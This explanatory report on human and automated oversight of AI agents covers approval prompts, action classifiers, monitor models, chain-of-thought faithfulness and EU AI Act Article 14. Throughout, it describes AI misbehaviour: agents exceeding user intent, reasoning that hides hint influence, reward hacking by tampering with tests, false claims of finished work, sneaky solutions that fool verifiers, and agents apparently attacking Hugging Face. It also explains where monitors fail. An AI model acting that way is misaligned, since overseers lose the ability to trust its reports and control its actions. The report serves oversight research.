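A sandbox can reliably block file changes outside the project, but it can't guarantee that what the agent does inside the boundary is harmless. Anthropic warns in its documentation that an agent with network access can leak any data it can read, and that an agent with write access to a project can damage its code. One form of the sandbox covers only shell commands, while the agent's file tools and connections to other services run outside it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that the company had to revise its designs after failures at such boundaries and along network routes it had deliberately left open.

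Setting a boundary in advance moves the difficult decision from the middle of the work to the beginning. Whoever sets the boundary has time to think and can get help from a security specialist. But a mistake in the boundary affects every later session, and the developer may get no prompt that reveals it.

### Sorting by stakes and reversibility

Most of what a coding agent does is easy to undo, so asking a person to approve all of it wastes their attention. Anthropic analysed 998,481 actions that its models took through its public API and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions, and nobody could inspect the underlying data. If its classifications are right, about 8,000 of the actions were irreversible. Still, a system could probably drop most of its questions and keep those about actions that can't be undone.

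If a developer is willing to spend ten minutes in total on an agent's 100 requests, each gets an average of 6 seconds. That is enough to read a short command but not to open the script it runs. If 80 of the requests are for actions classed as reversible, and the agent stops asking about these, the other 20 can get 30 seconds each.

Suppose that developers catch 15% of dangerous requests when they spend 6 seconds on each and 60% when they spend 30 seconds. Suppose also that the sorting wrongly classes one dangerous request in ten as reversible.

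| Arrangement | Prompts | Seconds per prompt | Dangerous requests that reach the developer | Dangerous requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent asks about everything | 100 | 6 | 100% | 15% |
| It stops asking about reversible actions | 20 | 30 | 90% | 54% |
| As above, but the developer still answers in 6 seconds | 20 | 6 | 90% | 13.5% |
| The sorting lets most dangerous requests through | 20 | 30 | 20% | 12% |

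With these numbers, even poor sorting helps as long as more than a quarter of the dangerous requests still reach the developer, since 25% × 60% = 15%. But the developer has to spend the saved time on the remaining requests. Someone who still answers each one in 6 seconds saves eight minutes but catches slightly fewer dangerous requests than before. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues more generally that human attention is limited, so a system that refers more actions to a person can be less safe than one that refers fewer.

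The hard part is deciding which actions are reversible. A developer can restore an overwritten file from version control, but not changes that were never saved there. Publishing a password is irreversible even if someone deletes the page a minute later. The system also has to make this decision before it acts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that when an agent asks only after an irreversible action, the person has been notified but has no control.

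Letting users write the rules doesn't necessarily solve this. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared such rules with approval of each action and with automated review. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, and their own rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. People had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when prompted. *Options, Not Clicks* offers a more modest improvement, in which "Always Allow" applies only within a specific boundary instead of to everything a tool can do, so a hasty click permits less.

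### A classifier that decides what needs a person

A classifier is a model that allows or blocks actions. It doesn't get tired, and unlike a fixed rule, it can take the user's request into account. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit the project without the classifier's approval. Most other actions, including shell commands, go through two stages. A fast filter allows or blocks each action, and blocks uncertain cases. A slower stage then reasons about whatever the filter blocked. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's employees, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

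When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person for approval.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files it has read. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and instructions hidden in a file are less likely to influence the decision. But the classifier also can't tell whether the agent looked up the name of a job it is trying to cancel or made it up. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a different design for Codex, the company's coding agent, in which the reviewer normally receives the agent's messages and tool outputs. This reviewer has more context, but also more text that could mislead it. Anthropic found that adding the agent's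 messages and tool outputs made its own classifier worse at catching overeager actions.

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers caught 13.6%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed only 6 that a tester refused. This is the best evidence for the classifier, but the dangers were obvious and the testers were inattentive.

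The classifier did less well on subtler cases, missing 17% of the 52 real actions Anthropic collected in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic says that for someone who reviews every action carefully, the classifier is "arguably a regression".

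Later results are harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and they may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Separately, the security firm Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents with instructions planted in the material they read. None of its attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode's safeguards, so the models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of that result.

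### Reviewing the finished work

The developer can also let the agent finish and then inspect everything it changed. A whole change is easier to understand than one seen in pieces, and the developer can run tests on it and review it at a convenient time. For work that stays inside a sandbox and under version control, this may be a better use of the developer's attention than answering approval prompts.

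Review at the end comes too late to prevent a leaked password or a deleted database, and it can become superficial. Salerno and colleagues cite research in which changes written partly by AI received fewer recorded comments and reviews, and entered the project faster, than changes written by people alone. Some of those changes may have been simpler, so this doesn't prove that reviewers neglected them. But the amount to review is growing. Anthropic says business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more sets of changes for review.

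Earlier checkpoints may help. In another experiment that Salerno and colleagues cite, 48 participants preferred confirming work at intermediate points to confirming it only at the end. This preference doesn't show whether they caught more errors.

### Does supervising an agent make people worse at it?

The alternatives so far all try to use a person's attention better. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make a more serious claim, that using agents erodes the abilities that supervision depends on. Their argument runs as follows:

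1. Testing can't cover everything a flexible agent might do, so somebody has to judge its actions while it works.
2. Judging them takes attention, knowledge of the task and an understanding of what the agent has already done.
3. Current products make this hard. They produce more material than a person can read, ask the user to pursue a goal and check for danger at the same time, and present information in a way that suits the agent's processing.
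4. People who delegate the work get less practice at it, so their skill and critical judgement decline, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators.
5. Developers may then use approvals from tired people to train or evaluate later agents. If so, they could reward confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to approve, which would weaken supervision further.

The paper is a position paper and reports no new experiment. Its support for the third step is fairly good. It includes interviews in which experienced developers said they treated a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do, and passing tests as proof that code was correct. Anthropic's results with planted commands, which the paper doesn't discuss, also support the claim that people approve without checking.

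The fourth step is less well supported for coding agents. Bainbridge's argument makes it plausible, but much of the newer evidence comes from other tasks, such as writing essays with a language model, or from personal accounts in blog and forum posts. A decline within one session shows fatigue, which may pass overnight. To show lasting loss of skill, researchers would have to follow developers for months and test them without the agent. The fifth step is a hypothesis, which Mitchell and colleagues call a potential feedback loop.

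They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns a document for someone to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that someone must authorise as a plan unfolds. This difference is real but doesn't rule out adaptation. Anthropic's experienced users had changed how they supervised, though nobody has shown that their new method catches more harm.

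Mitchell and colleagues divide the remedies between the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them. Builders can ask people to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, group related actions into one review, and reserve approval for decisions that need human judgement. Employers can schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and stop rewarding them for volume alone. They can also plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers notice. Unlike approval rates, this method, which Anthropic's experiment also used, would give an employer a direct measure of whether prompts work.

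Planted errors and records of how long people spend on each decision are a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and an employer could use them to judge performance. People may also dislike the extra effort these measures require. The proposals draw on research into other kinds of automation, and the paper doesn't test the combination on coding agents.

### Writing human authority into the procedure

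In *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026) propose "Non-Delegable Junctures" to reduce reliance on vigilance. These are steps that a person must perform because doing them properly means using human judgement. The software enforces this: it does not continue until the person has made their contribution.

They develop the idea for qualitative content analysis, a research method that sorts passages of text into categories. A person decides which concepts belong to the field, controls the list of categories, and discusses the finished list with colleagues or the people concerned. One agent may suggest categories. A second agent, which shares no working memory with the first, can apply them only after the discussion has been recorded. Readers can then trace each classification to a human decision without having to trust the agent's account of its reasoning.

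A software team could require a named developer to write down, before an agent starts, what the program must do and which data the agent must never touch. The release system would reject any change that lacked this document. Writing a requirement takes more thought than pressing "approve", and the developer does it before the agent's proposal can influence them.

But the procedure guarantees only that a person acts, not that they act carefully. In Lehle and Kaesmayr's example, a person accepts, modifies or rejects categories that an agent proposes, and this could become as automatic as answering approval prompts. Lehle and Kaesmayr present no empirical test and say that each field would have to identify its own steps. The idea is most promising for decisions that are few, important and possible to make in advance, so it won't help a developer judge an unexpected command.

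### The defaults in late 2026

*Reframing LLM Agent Security* said in May 2026 that no commercial product had adopted screening that adapts to risk. That was out of date by 14 August, when Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, unless the user had chosen another setting. On 22 October, it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow the next week on the same plans. Anthropic was to notify administrators at large companies before the change reached them.

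As of May, OpenAI's documentation still made a person the default reviewer of Codex's requests. According to *Agent approvals & security*, when Codex runs on a developer's own computer, it starts without network access and can write only to the active workspace. In the setting that OpenAI recommends as lower risk, Codex asks for approval when it needs to go beyond these limits. Users can have a second agent review those requests instead. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents this option as an alternative to both frequent approval and unrestricted access. The sandbox's limits stay the same whether a person or an agent reviews the request.

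Both companies have therefore moved routine decisions from the developer into software, though OpenAI leaves more of the choice to the user. The developer keeps the decisions that the software can't settle and those that matter most. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. A developer who normally works in auto mode has mostly stopped reviewing actions, but will have to review them carefully when the stakes are highest.

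## AI systems that watch other AI systems for people

A classifier that approves a coding agent's actions one at a time can miss a problem that is visible only across many of them. In 2026, OpenAI gave some staff limited access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed, and a series of acceptable-looking steps could lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access and, before restoring it, added a monitor model, which is an AI system that reads another AI system's actions or reasoning and flags some of them for people. This monitor follows the whole run and can pause it and alert the user, who reviews the record and decides whether the work should continue.

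People could not do all this reading themselves. Suppose a company runs 100 agents, and each produces 30,000 words of reasoning, commands and results a day. At 250 words a minute, reading each day's 3 million words would take 200 hours, so the company would need about 33 people reading six hours a day. The vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited suggest that few of them would read carefully for more than about half an hour.

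### From a record to a decision

In a hypothetical case, a company asks an agent to remove old test data, and the agent takes 4,000 actions over two days. The person at the end of the process may not see everything that happened.

1. Software saves the agent's commands, their results and any reasoning the agent wrote down. The record leaves out whatever the model calculated without putting it into words, and any effects on systems that keep no log.
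2. The monitor model reads the record and gives it a score of 0.83 out of 1 for the risk that the agent exceeded its instructions. The score doesn't show whether the monitor found one serious deletion or a dozen trivial ones.
3. The company has set the threshold at 0.8, so the software flags the record. A record that scored 0.79 would get no flag, and to the staff it would look the same as one that scored 0.01.
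4. The monitor writes a summary, which reports that the agent deleted a table of customer data. It omits a message from the first morning in which the table's owner asked for the deletion.
5. An employee with five minutes to spare reads the summary and marks the case as a problem. Engineers who later use this answer to adjust the monitor can't tell how sure the employee was, or whether they opened the record.

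The employee has judged the monitor's account of the agent, which may be misleading even if every sentence in it is true. The company could reduce this risk by linking each claim in the summary to the part of the record that supports it. The employee could then confirm the deletion quickly, but would still need to search the record for the missing permission.

### How much the two stages catch

If the monitor flags 90% of real problems and people confirm 80% of those, together they catch

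0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, or 72%.

Out of 100 real problems, the monitor misses 10, and people wrongly dismiss 18 that it had flagged. In this example, the company would gain more by helping its staff than by improving the monitor:

| Arrangement | Monitor flags | People confirm | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Better monitor | 99% | 80% | 79% |
| Better summaries and more time for staff | 90% | 95% | 86% |
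| Lower threshold, with many more false flags | 99% | 60% | 59% |

The last row is possible because the two percentages affect each other. Suppose the 100 problems are in 100 separate records out of 10,000, and the monitor wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900. Staff then receive 90 correct flags and 495 false ones. Only 15% of the flags are correct, a positive predictive value about as low as that of many sepsis alerts. At ten minutes per flag, reviewing them all takes almost 98 hours. If staff hurry or come to expect false alarms, they will dismiss more of the real problems.

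### Checking the records nobody flagged

A company that looks only at flagged records can't know what share of problems its monitor catches, because it never learns about the ones the monitor missed. One remedy is to test the monitor on known failures. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and those they missed were all judged low severity. This is useful evidence, but the replays could include only kinds of failure that someone had already found.

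Staff can read a random sample of the unflagged records to look for other kinds of problems. As with a learned system that passes every trial, if a sample of *n* records contains no problem, then at most about 3/*n* of all unflagged records contain one, at 95% confidence.

In the example, 9,415 records have no flag. If staff read 300 of them and find nothing wrong, up to 1% of the unflagged records, or about 94, could still contain a problem. The monitor flagged 90 real problems, so its true detection rate could be as low as 90 ÷ (90 + 94) = 49%. The limit is higher if the sample does contain problems:

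| Unflagged records read | Problems found | Upper limit on share with a problem | Problems missed, at most | Monitor's detection rate, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 94 | 49% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | 149 | 38% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 9 | 91% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 0.26% | 24 | 79% |

Checking a good monitor can take longer than using it. If the monitor has missed 10 problems, a sample of 3,000 records will contain about three of them, as in the last row. At ten minutes per record, reading that sample takes 500 hours, five times as long as reviewing every flag.

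The limit also assumes that the readers notice every problem in the records they read. If they notice only 80%, the limit for 300 clean records rises from 1% to 1.25%. A sample describes only the period it came from, so the company needs a new sample when it changes the agent or gives it a different kind of work. Sampling is a good way to find common failures that the monitor misses, but it is unlikely to find a disaster that occurs once in 100,000 records.

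### Written reasoning as a display

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer or act. A person or a monitor model can use this text as a display of what the agent is doing and why. But unlike the designers of a plant display, a model's developers haven't chosen what the text shows. A reader who assumes the written reasoning contains everything that determined the answer could be misled, much as the valve light misled the operators at Three Mile Island.

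Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that favoured one option. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in their tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so length does not indicate honesty. In another test, models learned through training to exploit hints for reward, and their reasoning disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

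Both models date from early 2025, and later results vary widely. Young put six kinds of hint into 498 questions and tested 12 models with public weights. The share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model. A model's training method predicted this share better than its size did. The share is also difficult to measure. In related work, Young applied three automated methods to the same 10,276 cases and got rates that differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points.

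A monitor that reads only a model's final answers would also miss most acknowledgements of hints. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise a hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. The models may also have left the hints out because answers are usually short and nobody had asked about the hints.

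Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard questions without them. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

A study Young cites has a more encouraging result for people who want to detect harm. On 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This result covers only one model and one kind of puzzle, but if other models behave similarly, their reasoning could be a good source of warnings even if it is a poor account of ordinary decisions.

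### Measuring whether a monitor can use it

A model's written reasoning can be incomplete and still reveal what a monitor needs to know. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues therefore measure how accurately a monitor can predict a particular property of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. This accuracy depends on the monitor as well as the agent. For example, a monitor that can't read French can't use reasoning written in French, even if that reasoning is perfectly faithful.

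Their 13 evaluations use three methods. In the first, they change something in the agent's input, such as adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can detect the change's influence. In the second, they set problems that have only a few known solutions and test whether the monitor can tell which one the agent used. In the third, they use tasks whose outcome reveals what the agent did. For example, if an agent passes every test on an impossible programming task, it must have cheated, perhaps by tampering with the tests.

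The score is the share of misbehaviour cases the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of harmless cases it leaves alone. Random guessing gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and flagging everything gives 1 × 0 = 0. Because the score doesn't depend on how common misbehaviour is, researchers can use it to compare agents that misbehave at different rates, but they can't tell from it how many flags will be false. A monitor that judges 99% of each kind of case correctly scores 0.98, but if one record in 1,000 contains misbehaviour, only about 9% of its flags will be correct.

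The score for hints is also generous. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model picks the hinted option 25% of the time by chance and 85% of the time with the hint. The hint must explain at least (85 − 25) ÷ 85 = 71% of the answers that match it, so a monitor that flags 71% of them gets full marks for detection, even though the hint actually caused 94% in this case. The score uses the minimum because researchers usually can't know the true share.

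Monitors that saw only an agent's reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only its actions and answers, and those that saw everything generally did best. Agents with longer reasoning were easier to monitor. Monitoring was weak in some cases, including when an agent's tools had failed and it falsely claimed to have finished. This lie requires no planning, so the reasoning may contain no trace of it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the same research, also reports very low scores on a test of whether models side with the user when judging a personal dispute.

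In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) measured whether a person can follow a model's reasoning and whether that reasoning includes everything needed to reach the same output. Several leading models did well on both, but the researchers present this as a measure of models' normal behaviour, to be used alongside tests of models that deliberately evade monitoring.

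Developers could also lose this display by changing how models work. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that some newer designs reason in internal numbers instead of words, which would leave people and monitors with much less to read. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, rewarding good results, could also encourage shorter or stranger reasoning. Guan and colleagues followed two of OpenAI's large training runs and found no lasting decline in the score, though it fell noticeably midway through one. Two runs at one company are too few to show that larger runs will be safe.

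### Answers that a weaker model can check

Another approach is to train a model to give answers that are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this with school mathematics and models from the GPT-4 family. They first trained a model only to get correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on solutions from less heavily trained models, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

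The alternative used a large "prover", which wrote solutions, and a "verifier" trained with about a thousandth of the computing power. Each round went as follows:

1. The verifier learned to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover practised two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it earned them for convincing but incorrect solutions.
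3. The researchers added the new solutions to the verifier's training material, so that the same trick would be less likely to work in the next round.

Over several rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and people judged them faster and more accurately. But the model gained only half as much accuracy as it did when trained for correctness alone. For example, if training for correctness alone raised accuracy from 50% to 80%, this method would raise it to 65%. Kirchner and colleagues call the difference a "legibility tax".

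A reader can check a solution without knowing how the model found it, because they only have to confirm that each step is valid, as with the path through the maze. But the researchers knew the right answer to every problem, so the experiment doesn't show how to train a model this way when nobody knows the answer. They also used only one set of problems.

Later work at OpenAI has been more cautious about training the reasoning itself. Guan and colleagues say that the company avoids directly rewarding or penalising the reasoning's style or content. To test what could happen otherwise, they rewarded a model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. The reasoning became much shorter and sometimes consisted of a single filler word, such as "Weasel". This was a deliberate attempt to make reasoning useless, whereas Kirchner and colleagues rewarded clarity. Still, a model trained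 to satisfy a checker with its reasoning might learn to leave out whatever the checker dislikes. To avoid this, Kirchner and colleagues suggested leaving the reasoning alone and having the model write a separate proof for the reader.

Developers can also make monitoring easier through their choice of model. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can nearly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The company calls the extra computing and slightly lower capability a "monitorability tax". Another option, which takes less computing, is to question the agent after it answers, and only when something looks suspicious. In early tests, this helped monitors, mainly because the reasoning the agent wrote before replying was more informative than the replies.

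### Shared blind spots

The case for monitor models is strongest where nobody would otherwise read the record. A monitor can read all of it, and a company can improve the monitor's judgement by giving it more computing time. The monitor doesn't have to be as capable as the agent. OpenAI found that a weaker monitor watching a stronger agent improved when it reasoned for longer, and improved faster when it could see the agent's reasoning. A company could therefore monitor a newer model with an older one that it has studied for longer.

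The main objection is that the two models may make the same mistakes, particularly if one company trained both on similar data. If the agent wrongly believes that a command is harmless, the monitor may believe it too. A second monitor would help only to the extent that it misses different things. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of problems. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1%. But if there is a shared blind spot that covers 5% of all problems, and their other mistakes are independent, both will miss

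0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05 ÷ 0.95)² = 0.053, or 5.3%.

The second monitor then cuts misses by about half instead of nine tenths, and a third with the same blind spot would catch almost nothing more.

Kirchner and colleagues found some evidence for the objection. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool over successive rounds. They suspected that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model, though they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power also failed, perhaps because it was too weak to check the solutions, so using a much simpler monitor does not always solve the problem.

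Similarity may also make a monitor look better than it is. Guan and colleagues used only OpenAI models as monitors, and they acknowledge that OpenAI's agents may have scored well partly because the monitors were familiar with how such models write. They also found a few cases in real training runs where text in an agent's final response misled the monitor. They suggest studying monitors that are given different parts of the record, since a monitor that never receives the final response can't be misled by it.

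A company could use models from different developers, but these may have learned from much of the same text. People have blind spots too, but probably not all the same ones. Having people read random unflagged records is therefore a more independent check, as long as they read the original record before seeing the monitor's opinion.

### Half an hour to rule out a problem

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a larger system for watching the company's models during training and testing. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The investigators use more computing power to examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system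 pages the safety, security and research teams. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

This is a sensible rule for people who arrive knowing little about what has happened, because they don't have to prove something is wrong before they stop it. It also gives the decision to teams that include safety and security staff. In the arrangement OpenAI described in July, the user made the decision, and a user waiting for the agent's results may have a reason to dismiss the alert.

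But the system is too slow to prevent rapid damage. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, so an agent could keep working for an hour even if everyone met their targets. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 360 actions in that hour. Other safeguards have to contain it in the meantime, unless the monitor can pause the run by itself, as the one described in July can.

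A monitor also can't help with work it doesn't cover. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI's technical report on an attack on the AI company Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026 shows that OpenAI's staff didn't learn until 20 July that their own agents had probably carried it out. By August, OpenAI required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as one it calls Sol. For Astra, a more powerful, then-unreleased model, it required monitoring of all tool use.

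OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company didn't disclose what share of its total computing this was. It also reports a warning from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that a model's reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect its motives. The detectors partly address this because they inspect the model's internal activity rather than what it writes. But OpenAI's August statement gives no figures for how many problems the detectors or investigators miss, or how often staff wrongly dismiss an alarm, so outsiders can't calculate what share of problems the whole system catches.

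## Article 14 of the EU AI Act

OpenAI can change its own 30-minute rule, but companies in the European Union will have less choice. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses, along with AI in regulated products such as medical devices and machinery.

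The Act gives duties to both a system's provider, which develops it and puts it on the market, and its deployer, which uses it. If a software company sells an employer a learned system for ranking job applicants, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The human operator is probably one of the employer's recruiters.

### What the provider builds and what it leaves to the deployer

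*Article 14*, in the text on the European Commission's website current as of 27 July 2026, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build them into the system where this is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

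This leaves the provider a lot of freedom. The company selling the applicant-ranking system could build a screen that flags unusual applications, or it could tell employers to have a recruiter check a sample every week. The second option is probably cheaper for the provider but gives the employer more work. Article 14 doesn't say which is better.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to take measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the provider's instructions, and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer can't meet the oversight requirement by appointing a junior recruiter who isn't allowed to reject a ranking. But the employer depends on the instructions to know what the recruiter should look for. If the instructions omit a weakness, as the 737 MAX's manuals omitted MCAS, the employer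 can follow them exactly and still leave the recruiter unprepared.

### What the operator would have to see

Article 14 lists five things that the provider must enable the operator to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". It mentions interface tools but doesn't specify what they should display. For the applicant-ranking system, a reasonable interface might show the following:

| What the operator must be able to do | What the interface would have to show |
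|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice anomalies | Error rates in tests on similar applicants, and a warning when applications differ from the training data or the pattern of results changes |
| Stay aware of automation bias | How often the operator has accepted known errors planted among the real results |
| Interpret the output correctly | What a score of 70 means, how uncertain it is, and which parts of the application affected it |
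| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A control beside each result, confirmation that a change took effect, and a list of decisions already sent to applicants |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Whether the system has actually stopped, and what happened to unfinished applications |

The stop control would need to show that the system has stopped, not only that someone pressed the button. At Three Mile Island, a light misled operators because it showed only that a command had been sent. Helping operators interpret the system's output is harder. Clinicians who saw accurate heat maps of a biased model still followed its predictions.

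The duty on automation bias is the weakest. A provider could argue that a permanent on-screen warning keeps the operator aware of the problem, but awareness doesn't necessarily change what people do. For example, the Volvo drivers who hit an obstacle had been told they might have to intervene.

### Dates, guidelines and standards

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment or education, and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14.

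The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) acknowledges in its preamble that late technical standards and national enforcement arrangements have made compliance harder than expected. It also relaxes a general duty on staff training, so that providers and deployers must now take measures to support the development of their staff's "AI literacy" rather than ensure that it is sufficient. The separate requirement for competent operators remains.

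Standards matter because courts will presume that a provider who follows them has complied. But *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that a court could still find that provider's oversight ineffective. The standards' writers must therefore decide what "effective" means, with little help from Article 14.

Official guidance is still incomplete. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists guidelines that the Commission has yet to issue, including some on risk management and quality management. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The *Human Oversight Guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, deals specifically with Article 14 but refers to the 2024 version of the Act.

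### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues, who work in computer science, law, philosophy and psychology, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that an operator is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

1. **Causal power:** the operator can change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button that doesn't work gives no such power.
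2. **Epistemic access:** the operator knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a suitable response.
3. **Self-control:** the operator can decide on an action and carry it out, which may be impossible for someone who is exhausted or has watched an uneventful screen for hours.
4. **Fitting intentions:** the operator wants to reduce the risk and has no stronger reason to ignore it.

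Article 14 doesn't fully cover these conditions. Letting the operator override and stop a system gives them causal power, and the duties on understanding and interpretation support epistemic access. But the list doesn't mention the system's input. A recruiter may understand a low score without knowing that the software misread the applicant's employment dates. Sterz and colleagues also find it odd that the article singles out automation bias when exhaustion, low motivation and other biases can do similar damage.

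Article 14 barely addresses operators' intentions. In one of the paper's examples, a human resources manager must both hire the best candidates and prevent unfairness. If the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to interview people who appear less suitable, the two duties conflict. Making operators accountable for their decisions may encourage them to pay attention, but if they have to write a report every time they override the system, they may accept results they believe are wrong.

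The four conditions are a conceptual proposal, and no experiment has shown what share of errors operators who meet them catch. The conditions also do not specify how much knowledge or power is enough. Sterz and colleagues consider this vagueness necessary because operators' needs vary by setting, but courts would still have to set a threshold.

### Which signals operators need

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee an AI system that marked students' tests. They worked in four groups of three, in computer science or psychology. Each person had 20 minutes to check the marks on two exercises with 41 answers each, which left less than 15 seconds per answer.

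Most participants began by marking the answers again themselves and comparing the results. They found this inefficient and frustrating. After discussing it, they preferred to concentrate on a subset, such as answers with zero or full marks, unusual answers, or cases where the AI system's marks would make a student fail.

The groups then designed interfaces on paper. They asked for confidence scores, highlights showing which parts of an answer had affected the mark, and ways to sort and filter the answers. Two groups left out a button for accepting or rejecting each test because it would have drawn them back into marking everything. The same concern applies to permission prompts, since asking operators for a decision on every item implies that every item needs one.

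Faas and colleagues recorded what the workshop participants wanted but did not measure whether the new designs helped anyone find more errors. Some popular ideas could make oversight worse. For example, two groups wanted the AI system to appear as a friendly character, which the researchers warn may increase bias.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general list of useful signals, including results that depart from the expected pattern, violations of known rules, valid confidence estimates, disagreement with an outside benchmark, and signs that current cases differ from the training data. An operator has to receive these signals in time, notice them and interpret them correctly. They then need the authority and skill to act, and an action they can take that would reduce the risk.

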